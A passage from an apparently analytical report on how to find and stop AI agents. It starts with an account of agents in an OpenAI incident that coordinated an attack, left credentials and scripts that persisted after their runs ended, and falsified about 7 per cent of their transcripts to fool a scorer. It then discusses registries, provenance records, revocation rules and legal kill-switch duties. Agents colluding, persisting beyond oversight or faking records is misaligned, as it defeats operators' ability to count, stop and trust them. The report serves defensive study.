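Shutting down the internal model family would not have stopped every attacker either. METR estimates that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, or about 35 of the 700, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Stopping ExploitGym caught agents running on either model, but might have missed the checkpoint that was found late if somebody was using it for other work.

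### Agents without reliable names

Before July, many research workloads used the same credential for the shared service, so a log entry under that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents could write to the new board without logging in, so nothing verified who had posted a message.

The agents chose their own names, often based on their task number. Several agents could have the same task, and therefore similar names. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task also took a name beginning with PHASEONE. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project.

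The agents also had trouble with names. On 13 July, one of them posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of the day, 19 of about 1,200 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

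METR did not become confident that a name usually belonged to one agent until it had nearly all the transcripts and could find where in them an agent wrote each message. A stop order addressed to names on the board during the attack could easily have reached the wrong agent.

### How complete the transcripts were

The first sets of transcripts OpenAI gave METR were far from complete. OpenAI provided about 80 and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in total. It had chosen them by searching for known signs of the intrusion, which tends to find agents that resemble those already identified.

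To test this set, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the writers of the same 15 messages and found the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. Treating the 285 as the full list would therefore have missed most of the activity.

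OpenAI then supplied the 1,196 transcripts from the search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR tested the larger set with 100 new messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent, leaving one without a match. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from agents outside the set, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance of finding one or fewer such messages in a sample of 100.

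This is a good test because it checks one record against another made by a different system. But the sample is more likely to include agents that posted often. The board had about 63,000 messages that were not files, so an agent that posted only once had about a 1 in 630 chance of appearing in the sample. The board was also incomplete. OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through the shared service, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

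METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that these transcripts included only a little over 90 per cent of the activity, partly because some end too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript had stopped. A background script sent the latest one, so at least the agent's machine was still running. METR thinks the agent was probably still running too, but could not confirm it.

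Machine resets caused other gaps in the transcripts. A reset returned an agent's memory and transcript to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. METR found one agent puzzling over messages it had sent but could not remember. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of these agents' activity from the transcripts.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

Agents deliberately falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Some added false output to a command, and others made the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one case it already knew about.

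All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and METR found little evidence that the agents wanted to deceive people. The steps an agent took to set up a falsification also remained visible in its transcript. METR found no sign that agents had managed to erase earlier entries, although many wanted to.

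The two reports seem to disagree about how much this matters. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the monitors use separate logs, but OpenAI does not say whether they do. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

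An agent that can falsify the result of a command could make it look as though it had ended a subagent that was still running. For a stop order, this is more worrying than the examples above. METR reports no case of this, but the risk is a good reason to check for running processes from outside the agent's machine.

Most of the transcripts were far too long to read in full, often millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. That model had also taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early graph, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

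### Access that outlasted the agents

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. The material let them create new administrator credentials and regain the earlier agents' access. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running in the system to do this. Counting and stopping every agent active on 13 July would still have left that access available to whoever found the material next.

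Some work also passed from one agent to another. As its budget ran low, PHASEONE10841 sent a file of notes to the later agent with the same task. That agent had far more budget left and used the notes to organise hundreds of others. Other agents left scripts to report to the board after their runs ended. Because ending runs was therefore not enough, OpenAI's responders also removed the agents' remaining footholds and began rebuilding the affected systems.

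### Parallel runs rather than offspring

The agents on the board were parallel runs that OpenAI's researchers had launched separately, not subagents spawned by one agent. OpenAI presumably had records of those launches, and the main difficulty was finding out which runs had joined in. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how many subagents a roster would miss if it depended on parent agents to report them. OpenAI's report also doesn't describe any agent copying its own weights.

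OpenAI stopped the runs through its control of the computers, and neither report describes asking the agents to halt, so the incident also did not test whether they would obey. OpenAI owned the model, ran the tests and could block the evaluation everywhere, but still needed ten days to find the last known checkpoint. The task would be harder for many organisations, because one whose agents run on other companies' models and machines could do less by itself.

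One incident cannot show how often similar ones happen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping from test environments or faking results. Misbehaviour is therefore not unique to this incident, but the number of cases does not give a rate, and most of them may have involved no difficulty in counting agents.

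### OpenAI's plan to halt agents by type

As of 26 August, OpenAI was developing a tool that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. If it had been available in July, they could have used it to stop every ExploitGym run on any model, and then every run of the internal model on any task.

The selection would depend on accurate labels. A search by model family would return the late-found checkpoint only if someone had recorded its family. Workloads and accounts that agents create for themselves may have no labels, so responders would still need to search for those separately.

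Other changes were further along by that date. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

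OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. The 30-minute rule might have changed that decision, because staff had already confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had ranked the alert among the most severe.

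OpenAI also wants evaluations to end automatically when staff do not respond to an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It was still working on both on 26 August. Some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, but its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold.

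## Registries of agents and how complete they can be

OpenAI's planned tool for halting agents would depend on labels, and a registry is the natural place to keep them. Several organisations have designed registries for AI agents, mostly to help people and programs find an agent to work with, but a stop order also has to reach agents that nobody was looking for.

### Catalogues, directories and live lists

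Public registers of AI tend to be catalogues, which list types of agent. An entry such as "invoice checker, version 2.1" stays correct whether no instances of that version are running or 5,000 are. According to Perez, the European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, and New York law provides for a published list of large developers. Neither would show how many agents are running.

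A directory gives an agent's network address, usually with a description of what the agent can do and how to log in. But the program at that address may start a new instance for every request. A stop order sent there could then reach a new instance started to receive it, while the older ones keep running.

A live list has one entry for each running instance. A person or program has to add the entry when the instance starts and close it when the instance ends. Only this kind of list resembles a military roll, which has an entry for each soldier. A business with 12 types of agent, 40 addresses and 900 running instances could tick off all 12 types and get a reply from all 40 addresses without learning how many of the 900 instances had stopped.

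### What each entry needs

For a stop order, each entry in a live list needs at least seven fields:

| Field | Example | What the operator needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identity | Invoice checker, run 4471 | Telling this instance from others that use the same model |
| Parent | Run 4402 | Finding everything that run 4402 started |
| Owner | Accounts team, with a duty telephone number | Asking what will break if the agent stops |
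| Host | Program on server 12; model at an outside company | Ending the process if the agent does not reply |
| Credentials | Reference numbers of two keys, without the keys themselves | Cutting off this agent's access and nobody else's |
| Last contact | 14:02:10 today | Spotting an agent that has gone silent |
| Way to stop | Address of the stop command and who may use it | Delivering the order |

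The host field often needs to list two hosts because, as Perez points out, an agent's program and its model usually run on different firms' servers. Stopping the model's server leaves the program running, possibly with actions already under way. The registry also needs entries for scheduled jobs.

An operator can select agents only by attributes the list records. Perez describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, if one agent's subagents misbehaved, an operator whose list doesn't record each agent's parent might have to stop every agent in the company.

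A registry can also become incomplete when an operator deletes an entry too early. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends deleting a retired agent's identity and passing the deletion on to every connected system. This removes permissions that somebody could otherwise misuse later. But if the operator deletes the entry before checking that the agent has ended, an agent that is still running may go unlisted, much as a US soldier is dropped from the rolls after 30 days' absence. It would be safer to withdraw the permissions but keep the entry, and to mark it "ended" only once there is evidence that the agent has ended.

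### Registration step by step

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) designed a registry for agents on people's own devices and built a working version. A central service called the Provider keeps the registry. In one test task, two people's calendar agents had to arrange a meeting.

A user first opens an account with an email address and a passphrase, and an outside identity service checks that the user is human. Registering an agent then takes six steps:

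1. The user names the agent and records its device and network address. The agent's identifier combines the user's email address with the chosen name.
2. The user creates the agent's cryptographic keys, including a batch of one-time keys that other agents will need to make contact.
3. The user writes a contact policy, which sets out who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each of them may have.
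4. The user logs in to the Provider and submits these details with signatures. The private keys stay with the agent.
5. The Provider checks that the identifier and address are unique and that the signatures are valid.
6. The Provider stores the entry and returns a signed confirmation, which the agent later shows to other agents.

Registration took about 15 milliseconds of computing on the user's side and 213 on the Provider's. At that speed, registering all 85 agents in the earlier example would have taken about 19 seconds, even one at a time, so computing time is no reason to leave subagents off a register.

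A registry's completeness depends partly on who may add agents to it. SAGA lets only verified human users register agents, because Syros and colleagues want to prevent agents from registering other agents without human oversight. An agent that starts four subagents therefore can't register them. Either a person registers all four, which could take longer than their whole task, or they run unregistered.

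Syros and colleagues also consider an agent that copies itself and gives the copy its keys. The Provider will not register the copy, so the copy has to use its parent's identity and can do only what the parent could. This limits the damage but makes the count of agents too low, since two agents share one entry.

Removing an agent from service in SAGA also does not necessarily stop it. A user can deactivate an agent, which prevents others from finding it, but a program already on the device could keep running until the user ends or uninstalls it. Agents that have already made contact communicate directly, using a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. Syros and colleagues write that deactivation also ends the use of these tokens, but the check they describe covers only the token's holder, expiry time and number of requests. An agent deactivated with 50 requests left might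 therefore be able to make all 50, unless the other agent learns of the deactivation some other way.

### Whether other schemes list instances and subagents

SAGA provides something fairly close to a live list of agent instances because it assumes that a user runs only one instance of a given agent on each device. Most other schemes are not designed to list instances.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches to registering agents. In one of them, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent's operator publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address. The card describes the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing how they work internally, so a card does not have to mention subagents.

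The NANDA Index, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps a small signed record for each agent, with links to fuller details stored elsewhere. Those details can change frequently, and the credentials used to verify them often last less than five minutes. The index is meant to change rarely, which keeps it fast when agents are numerous and short-lived. This design suits a directory, but a live list of running agents has to change every time an instance starts or ends.

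Microsoft's Entra Agent ID automatically adds agents created with two of Microsoft's own tools to the customer's directory, so nobody has to remember to register them. Singh and colleagues had too little technical documentation in 2025 to assess the system further, and they did not establish whether ten running instances of one agent would each have their own entry.

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, propose a directory modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. A typical name identifies version 2.1 of a text processor that translates documents and is made by "AcmeCorp". Owners have to renew entries periodically, and the registry can revoke them. Huang and colleagues want names to help represent relationships between agents, but their registration form has no field for a parent agent. Its free-form section for extra data could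 record the parent if everybody agreed on the format.

| Scheme | What one entry describes | Does it list every running instance? | Does it link subagents to parents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | An agent service at a web address | No | No |
| Agent Name Service | A provider's agent, with its capability and version | No | No field for this |
| NANDA Index | An agent identifier, which can lead to several addresses | Not necessarily | Singh and colleagues describe no such link |
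| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent created with Microsoft's tools | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAGA | One user's agent on one device | Only registered agents, and not their copies | No |

Singh and colleagues also cover AGNTCY, a directory that identifies each record by a fingerprint of its contents. Two instances with identical records would have the same fingerprint, as two copies of a weights file do. Several of these researchers are building NANDA or AGNTCY, and the group recommends combining the two, so their comparison isn't neutral. All of these projects set out to help agents find and trust each other, so the gap in the table is not a failure on their part.

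### Agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance a unique identifier, which is closer to what a stop order needs. The ID could also carry other information, such as the results of safety checks. They argue partly from the case where an agent splits a harmful task among subagents. Each subagent's part might look innocent, but the IDs could link them all to the agent that started them. A service could also use IDs to act against one harmful instance without blocking every other agent that uses the same model.

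Existing identifiers are poor at tracking agents. A login token usually works with only one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity on a shopping site with its activity at a bank. It also doesn't show which agent started another. Network addresses can change, and several users may share one.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of agent IDs. Attackers could steal IDs or use leaked records of an agent's activity to choose valuable targets. If they know which websites an agent often visits, they could plant malicious instructions there. IDs also help only if other parties recognise them. A website that deals with both agents and ordinary software can't easily demand an ID from every program, since ordinary software doesn't have one.

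Giving agents IDs does not by itself produce a list of them, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether agent IDs should have a register. Even with a register, a subagent would be traceable only if the program that started it had given it an ID and recorded its parent correctly. Signed records of parentage could make a false entry harder to pass off as genuine.

### Voluntary registers and gates

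The completeness of a register depends mostly on whether agents can work without registering. If they can, the register will list the agents of cooperative, organised owners but miss those that somebody forgot or wanted to hide, which may be the ones a stop order is needed for.

A gate makes registration a condition of something the agent needs, such as computing power, a credential or access to a service. The register then lists the agents that have to pass the gate, whether or not their owners cooperate. SAGA is such a gate for contact between agents. An agent needs a one-time key to contact another, and an unregistered agent without borrowed keys can't get one.

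Suppose a company has 500 agents. Of these, 420 use the company's account with a model provider, 50 use employees' private accounts, and 30 run an open-weight model on office computers. If the company requires agents to register before using its account, the register can list at most 420 of them, however strictly the company enforces the rule. If it instead requires agents to register before using the payment system, the register would list every agent that can make payments, whichever model it uses. The second register is better if the purpose of the stop order is to prevent payments, even if it has only 25 entries.

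Counting what passes through a gate may not give the number of agents. If the 420 agents share 60 keys, a register of keys has 60 entries. To register every agent, the company would have to issue each instance its own credential and stop using programs, such as Hermes, that give subagents their parent's key. Even then, an agent could share its credential with another. A gate on computing power has the same problem, because one loaded model can serve thousands of agents.

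A register that accepts any program is not much use either. South describes a registration method used with the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, which allowed any program to register and receive credentials. This produces many anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. An operator may therefore have a nearly complete register and still not know whom to contact.

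South also describes Web Bot Auth, a proposal for agents to sign their requests to websites. Sites could then admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones, which would give owners a strong reason to identify themselves. But the signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, so a website could use it to block a whole platform, though not necessarily to identify one instance.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

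An operator can estimate how many agents a register misses by comparing it with a second list from a different source. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a register contains 400 agents, network logs show 300, and 240 appear in both. The register therefore contains 240 of the 300 agents in the logs, or 80 per cent. If it also contains 80 per cent of all agents, the total is

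$$\hat N = \frac{400 \times 300}{240} = 500.$$

Suppose a register lists 400 agents, activity logs show 300, and 240 appear in both. If registered and unregistered agents are equally likely to appear in the logs, the register covers about 240/300 = 80% of all agents, which puts the total at about 500. The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different agents, so about 40 are on neither. A stop order sent only to registered agents would miss about 100, including 60 that appear only in the logs and about 40 that are on neither list.

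A standard calculation that accounts only for chance gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 482 to 518 agents in total, or 22 to 58 on neither list. That range is valid only if the method's assumptions hold, and they may well not hold for agents.

One assumption is that an agent on the register is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. Careful teams, however, probably both register their agents and send their traffic through the company's network, while careless teams do neither. In this invented example, the two lists are the same size as before:

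| Teams | Agents | In the register | In the logs | In both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 400 | 360 | 280 | 252 |
| Careless | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **300** | **256** |

The formula now gives about 469 agents, but there are 600. That would leave 25 on neither list, when the true number is 156. If the operator knows which team each listed agent belongs to, separate estimates give the correct totals here, exactly 400 and 200. The estimate for the careless teams depends on only four matches, though, so in practice it could easily be far off.

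The estimate can also be too high. If registered agents get a private connection that bypasses the logs, fewer agents will be on both lists. With 150 matches instead of 240, the estimate would be 800. Inconsistent names also raise the estimate. If 24 of the 240 agents on both lists have different names in each, the operator finds only 216 matches and estimates 556.

Hidden agents are worse because they don't affect the calculation at all. If another 100 agents have no entry in the register and run on machines outside the company's network, the figures are still 400, 300 and 240, so the estimate is still 500, although the true number may be 600. Copies that share an entry and a network identity with their original also go uncounted. A third list, such as bills for model use, can show that two lists overlap suspiciously often, but it can't reveal agents that are missing from all three.

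The lists must also cover the same period. If agents typically run for five minutes, comparing a register taken at nine o'clock with a full day of logs would produce a meaningless total. METR's check of OpenAI's transcripts avoided this problem because it compared two records of the same few days after the event.

Even a good estimate does not identify the missing agents. The 60 that appear only in the logs are the most useful result, because somebody can trace and stop them. The other 40 are a reason not to report that the stop is complete.

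### What the law requires

Legal duties could make registers more complete, but most existing duties concern other matters. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. The other four apply to a service or its use. For example, California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content.

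The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe halt. An organisation using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. No public authority may operate the button. The Act does not define a safe halt. This is a serious gap for an agent with subagents, because the button could halt the parent and leave the subagents running.

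None of the seven stopping requirements, as Perez describes them, includes a duty to list running instances or their descendants. Perez surveyed duties to stop, not duties to keep records, so a duty to list instances could exist elsewhere. Vietnam's national portal publishes information about systems but, like the EU's database, does not appear to list instances.

An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, came closer. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative under their control, which is hard without a list of derivatives. OpenAI's late discovery of a checkpoint in July 2026 shows why such a list would be useful. The bill would not have required a list of running agents, and California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

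A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require more proof. The sponsor's draft of 13 July covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

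This would fill a gap in the EU's Act, which has no duty to confirm a stop. But the draft does not require companies to keep a list of running instances or subagents, so an auditor might have nothing to check the confirmation against. That may not matter much if a company has to shut down its model completely, since cutting off the model affects every agent that depends on it, listed or not. It matters more if the Secretary orders the company to suspend one pattern of use, because the company then has to find every agent that fits the pattern.

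The draft also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but continued outside it, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, and it had not become law by the time of Perez's survey in October.

It is uncertain how much a legal duty would achieve by itself. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. In 35 of those involving autonomous systems, a stop would have been possible but was not available. Thirty of these cases lacked the technical means and only five lacked legal authority. This is weak evidence about the agents discussed here, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

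### Privacy, theft and failure

Registers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to real people could endanger those people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. South adds that an identifier used across many services could let someone build a detailed profile of its owner.

Both suggest ways to reveal less. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only to authorised parties, or an agent could prove that it has a given permission without revealing whose agent it is. South acknowledges that such proofs are still difficult to fit into existing identity standards. The intermediary may be enough for a stop order, because the operator needs only to reach the owner, not to publish a name. The objection is much weaker for a company's register of its own agents than for a register covering the whole internet.

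Identity theft is harder to guard against. In SAGA, a stolen token does not work for an agent with different keys, as Syros and colleagues confirmed in a test. But a thief who also takes the keys can pass as the original agent until somebody notices. A register that records how to stop each agent is also a tempting target, since an intruder could use it to halt useful agents or mark dangerous ones as ended. Perez therefore argues that systems should verify who sent a stop command and whether the sender has the authority to give it.

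SAGA limits sabotage by letting users deactivate only their own agents. But an operator with an urgent order to stop 400 agents might have to contact hundreds of owners. A company could instead let a few named people stop any agent but not edit or delete registry entries, so that a mistaken or malicious stop would at least leave the registry intact.

The last objection is that a central register is a single point of failure. Singh and colleagues prefer federated systems, in which several organisations each run a part, and NANDA also plans to host its index at 15 universities. Spreading a directory out in this way protects it, because a person looking for a translation agent can use whichever part still works. But an operator counting agents needs an answer from every part, and any unreachable part leaves an unknown number of agents out of the total.

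A company can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping identical copies of one register on several machines. It would then have to decide what happens when the copies lose contact with each other. If agents may start anyway, the copy the operator reads could be missing some of them. If each agent has to wait until most copies have recorded it, the list stays reliable, but a fault in the register can delay the company's work.

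## Records of where an agent came from

An operator who finds one misbehaving agent usually also needs to find the agent that started it, any other agents that parent started, and anything they have all started since. Provenance records make this possible by showing who started each agent, when, from which model and with whose authority. The records have to outlast the agent, because its subagents may still be running after it ends.

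Suppose responders find run 4471 deleting files. Its record lists run 4402 as its parent, and a search for other records with the same parent finds runs 4472 and 4473.

A standard vocabulary for such records already exists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model, which has a relation named "actedOnBehalfOf". Following that relation from one agent to the next reconstructs the whole chain of delegation. But according to *AIP* (2026), two common agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol and A2A, have no mechanism for recording that one agent delegated a task to another. *HDP* (2026) cites a 2025 index in which only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

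### Signed delegation records

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a record and whether somebody has changed it since. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, requires five items for each step in a chain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who vouches for the step | The company's login server |
| Who gave the permission | Run 4402 |
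| Who received it | Run 4471 |
| When | 14:02:10 today |
| What the recipient may do | Read invoices |

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) adds to the record an expiry time, a one-time number that prevents reuse, the number of steps back to the start of the chain, and a fingerprint of the output the agent released. For a stop order, the record should also identify the model the agent runs on, so responders can find every recorded agent that uses it.

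Suppose a manager authorises run 4402 to read and pay invoices, and run 4402 authorises run 4471 to read them. Combining the rules from these two designs, a program can check the chain in five steps:

1. Check every signature against a list of trusted keys.
2. Check that the recipient in each record is the giver in the next.
3. Check that the times are in order and that no record has expired.
4. Check that nobody passed on more authority than they had. Run 4402 could not have let run 4471 approve new suppliers.
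5. Compare the number of records with the number of steps the last record declares, in case somebody has left some out.

Each record in Liu and Yu's design also contains a fingerprint of its parent's record, so altering or removing a record in the middle breaks the link to the next one.

If only the organisation running the child agent signs the child's record, someone who steals that organisation's key can attach an agent to any parent whose record is visible. Responders would then search the wrong family of agents. Liu and Yu prevent this by requiring the parent's organisation to sign as well. The parent's signing service therefore has to be online whenever an agent delegates across organisations, and the delegation fails if the service refuses or does not reply.

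The second signature does not help when parent and child belong to the same organisation, because one stolen key is then enough to rewrite that part of the chain. Most subagents in the products described earlier probably belong to the same organisation as their parent.

Liu and Yu tested their software on 27,000 altered chains, and it accepted none. They treat this as a check of the software rather than proof that the design is secure, because they wrote the alterations themselves. In a small live test, the double-signed records raised the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds, about 5 per cent.

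A chain of this kind shows only an agent's ancestors. Run 4471 can carry the records that connect it to the manager, but those records contain nothing about run 4472. To find siblings and children, responders need all the records collected in one place where they can search by parent. Liu and Yu designed their chain to work without a shared log, which suits organisations that don't trust each other but means somebody else has to collect the records.

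### Revoking one link

Once an operator has the records, it still has to decide which relatives an order covers. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, published in August, give an exact rule for withdrawing a single delegation. They treat the records as a network $G$, with an arrow from each giver of authority to each recipient. Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be everyone whom the arrows connect to an original source of authority. Revoking a link $e$ then removes

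$$T = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

which means everyone who had authority with the link in place and has none without it.

Suppose user U authorises agents A and B. A starts C and D, and B also authorises C. If U then revokes A's authority, D loses its authority too, because it came only through A. C keeps its authority through B.

Two simpler rules give different results for the same withdrawal:

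| Rule | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| VERA | A and D |
| Revoke everything below the link | A, C and D |
| Revoke everything below the link, but only inside one company, when D runs at another | A and C |

VERA's rule suits ordinary withdrawals. If U has finished the project that A was working on, there is no reason to interrupt C's work for B. But the rule is wrong for an emergency stand-down. If somebody has taken control of A, C may be following A's instructions, and B's separate permission doesn't make those instructions safe. The order must reach A, C and D, even though B's work suffers. The operator can use the same records for this by asking for every descendant of A instead of every agent that has lost authority. Liu and colleagues accept that broader revocation is appropriate for other purposes, such as dealing with a stolen key.

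To stop everything under U, an operator has to revoke both of U's links, and the program has to remove both before it calculates which agents remain. If it calculates each revocation separately on the original network, revoking the link to A removes A and D, and revoking the link to B removes only B. Adding these results misses C. In tests on random networks, Liu and colleagues found that adding separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. They had chosen links into agents with several parents, where this mistake can happen, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

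Now suppose A also started E without recording it. E is not in $G$, so it is not in $\text{reach}(G)$ before or after the revocation, and the formula can never select it. Revoking everything below A would miss it too. VERA can produce a proof that its list is complete, but the proof compares the removed and surviving agents with a signed roster that also omits E, so it would pass while E was still running. Provenance can explain an agent that somebody has found and lead to its recorded relatives, but it cannot find an unrecorded agent.

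E may still be unable to do much. A service that requires a valid chain would reject E unless it borrowed A's credentials, and those should stop working when A loses its authority. E is most dangerous where services don't require a chain. If E started another agent, F, whose record shows E as its parent, F's chain would lead to an agent with no record. That would be a good reason to search for E, but the clue is missing if E has no recorded children.

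Liu and colleagues tested VERA on delegations recorded from LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's tests. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the 25 combinations. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had another valid parent, VERA preserved the agent, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn link removed it. The rule limited to one organisation gave the correct result in 49 per cent of 1,960 withdrawals. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

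VERA's perfect score is not very informative, because its own rule defined the right answers. It is more informative that the other rules often differ from VERA's and that the software is hard to fool. It rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to leave out a link. Calculating which agents to remove took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the proof took about half a second. But the researchers tested VERA on their own workflows, and it does not deliver the revocation to anyone, so an agent can continue to use a service that has not yet received it.

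### Replacement, forking and rollback

VERA's records become harder to interpret when agents change themselves. A self-modifying agent can rewrite its code, start an improved version, keep several versions running and later return to an old one. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to spend 100 units that creates two successors. Each stays within the original limit, so separate checks would approve both, but together they can spend 200.

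The proposed solution separates an agent's body, meaning its code and settings, from its "generation", which is one authorised lifetime of that body. A generation's identity combines a fingerprint of the body, including the choice of model, with the generation's parent and full ancestry and a new serial number. Two identical copies therefore have different identities once both are registered. A ledger outside the agents' control records what each generation may do, and a checkpoint checks the ledger before every protected action, such as a payment.

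The ledger handles each kind of change differently:

| Change | What happens to identity and authority |
|---|---|
| Replacement | The old generation loses its authority in the same step that activates the new one |
| Forking | The old generation ends and its children divide what it had left; 75 unspent units could become 40 and 35 |
| Revoking an ancestor | Every descendant fails its next check, including any that were offline |
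| Rollback | The old body returns as a new generation, which needs new approval; money already spent stays spent |

The checkpoint would therefore refuse the restored backup described earlier, provided that the operator had revoked the original agent in the ledger.

Revoking an ancestor also suits an emergency better than VERA's rule does, because each generation has only one parent and no second line of authority can keep a descendant authorized. A descendant can continue only if an independent authority issues it a new grant. But the scheme cannot represent an agent like C, which has authority from both A and B.

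Zhu and Wang prove that the scheme is safe under ten assumptions, two of which are especially demanding. Every protected action must pass through the checkpoint, and every generation after the first must have a registered parent before it becomes active. E breaks the second assumption. If the first holds, E cannot perform a protected action under an identity of its own, but it could act by any route that bypasses the checkpoint.

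Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, of which it should have allowed 14 and refused 18. It decided every case correctly with both of the ways of sending commands that they tried. A simpler rule that checked each generation against a fixed limit got 29 right, and one that revoked delegation links got 23. Zhu and Wang built these simpler rules themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how any particular product would perform. They also crashed the program at 16 points during a replacement. After it restarted, exactly one generation was active, either the old or the new.

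In further tests, the prototype was connected to one modified agent from each of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both, the checkpoint refused the old generation once the new one had taken over. These tests demonstrate the rules reasonably well, but the prototype does not verify who is calling it, so a copy that used a live generation's identity would be a harder test.

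### Recognising copied weights

A weights file can reach a new machine without any delegation record, and even slight further training gives the file a completely different fingerprint. The file's description may also omit its parent model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Researchers have therefore developed looser fingerprints, which measure how similar two models are.

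modelDNA compares samples of the numbers in the weights, because further training usually moves them only slightly. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a file of about 15 gigabytes. In a test on published models, it identified the right parent for all 13 models and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated ones. That is still a small test. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be nearly 3 per cent, which would mean almost 30 false matches in a search of 1,000 unrelated files.

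The method cannot recognise a new model trained on an old one's output, as in Hintze's experiment, because the two share no weights. Someone can also disguise a copy by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats three of modelDNA's four measurements.

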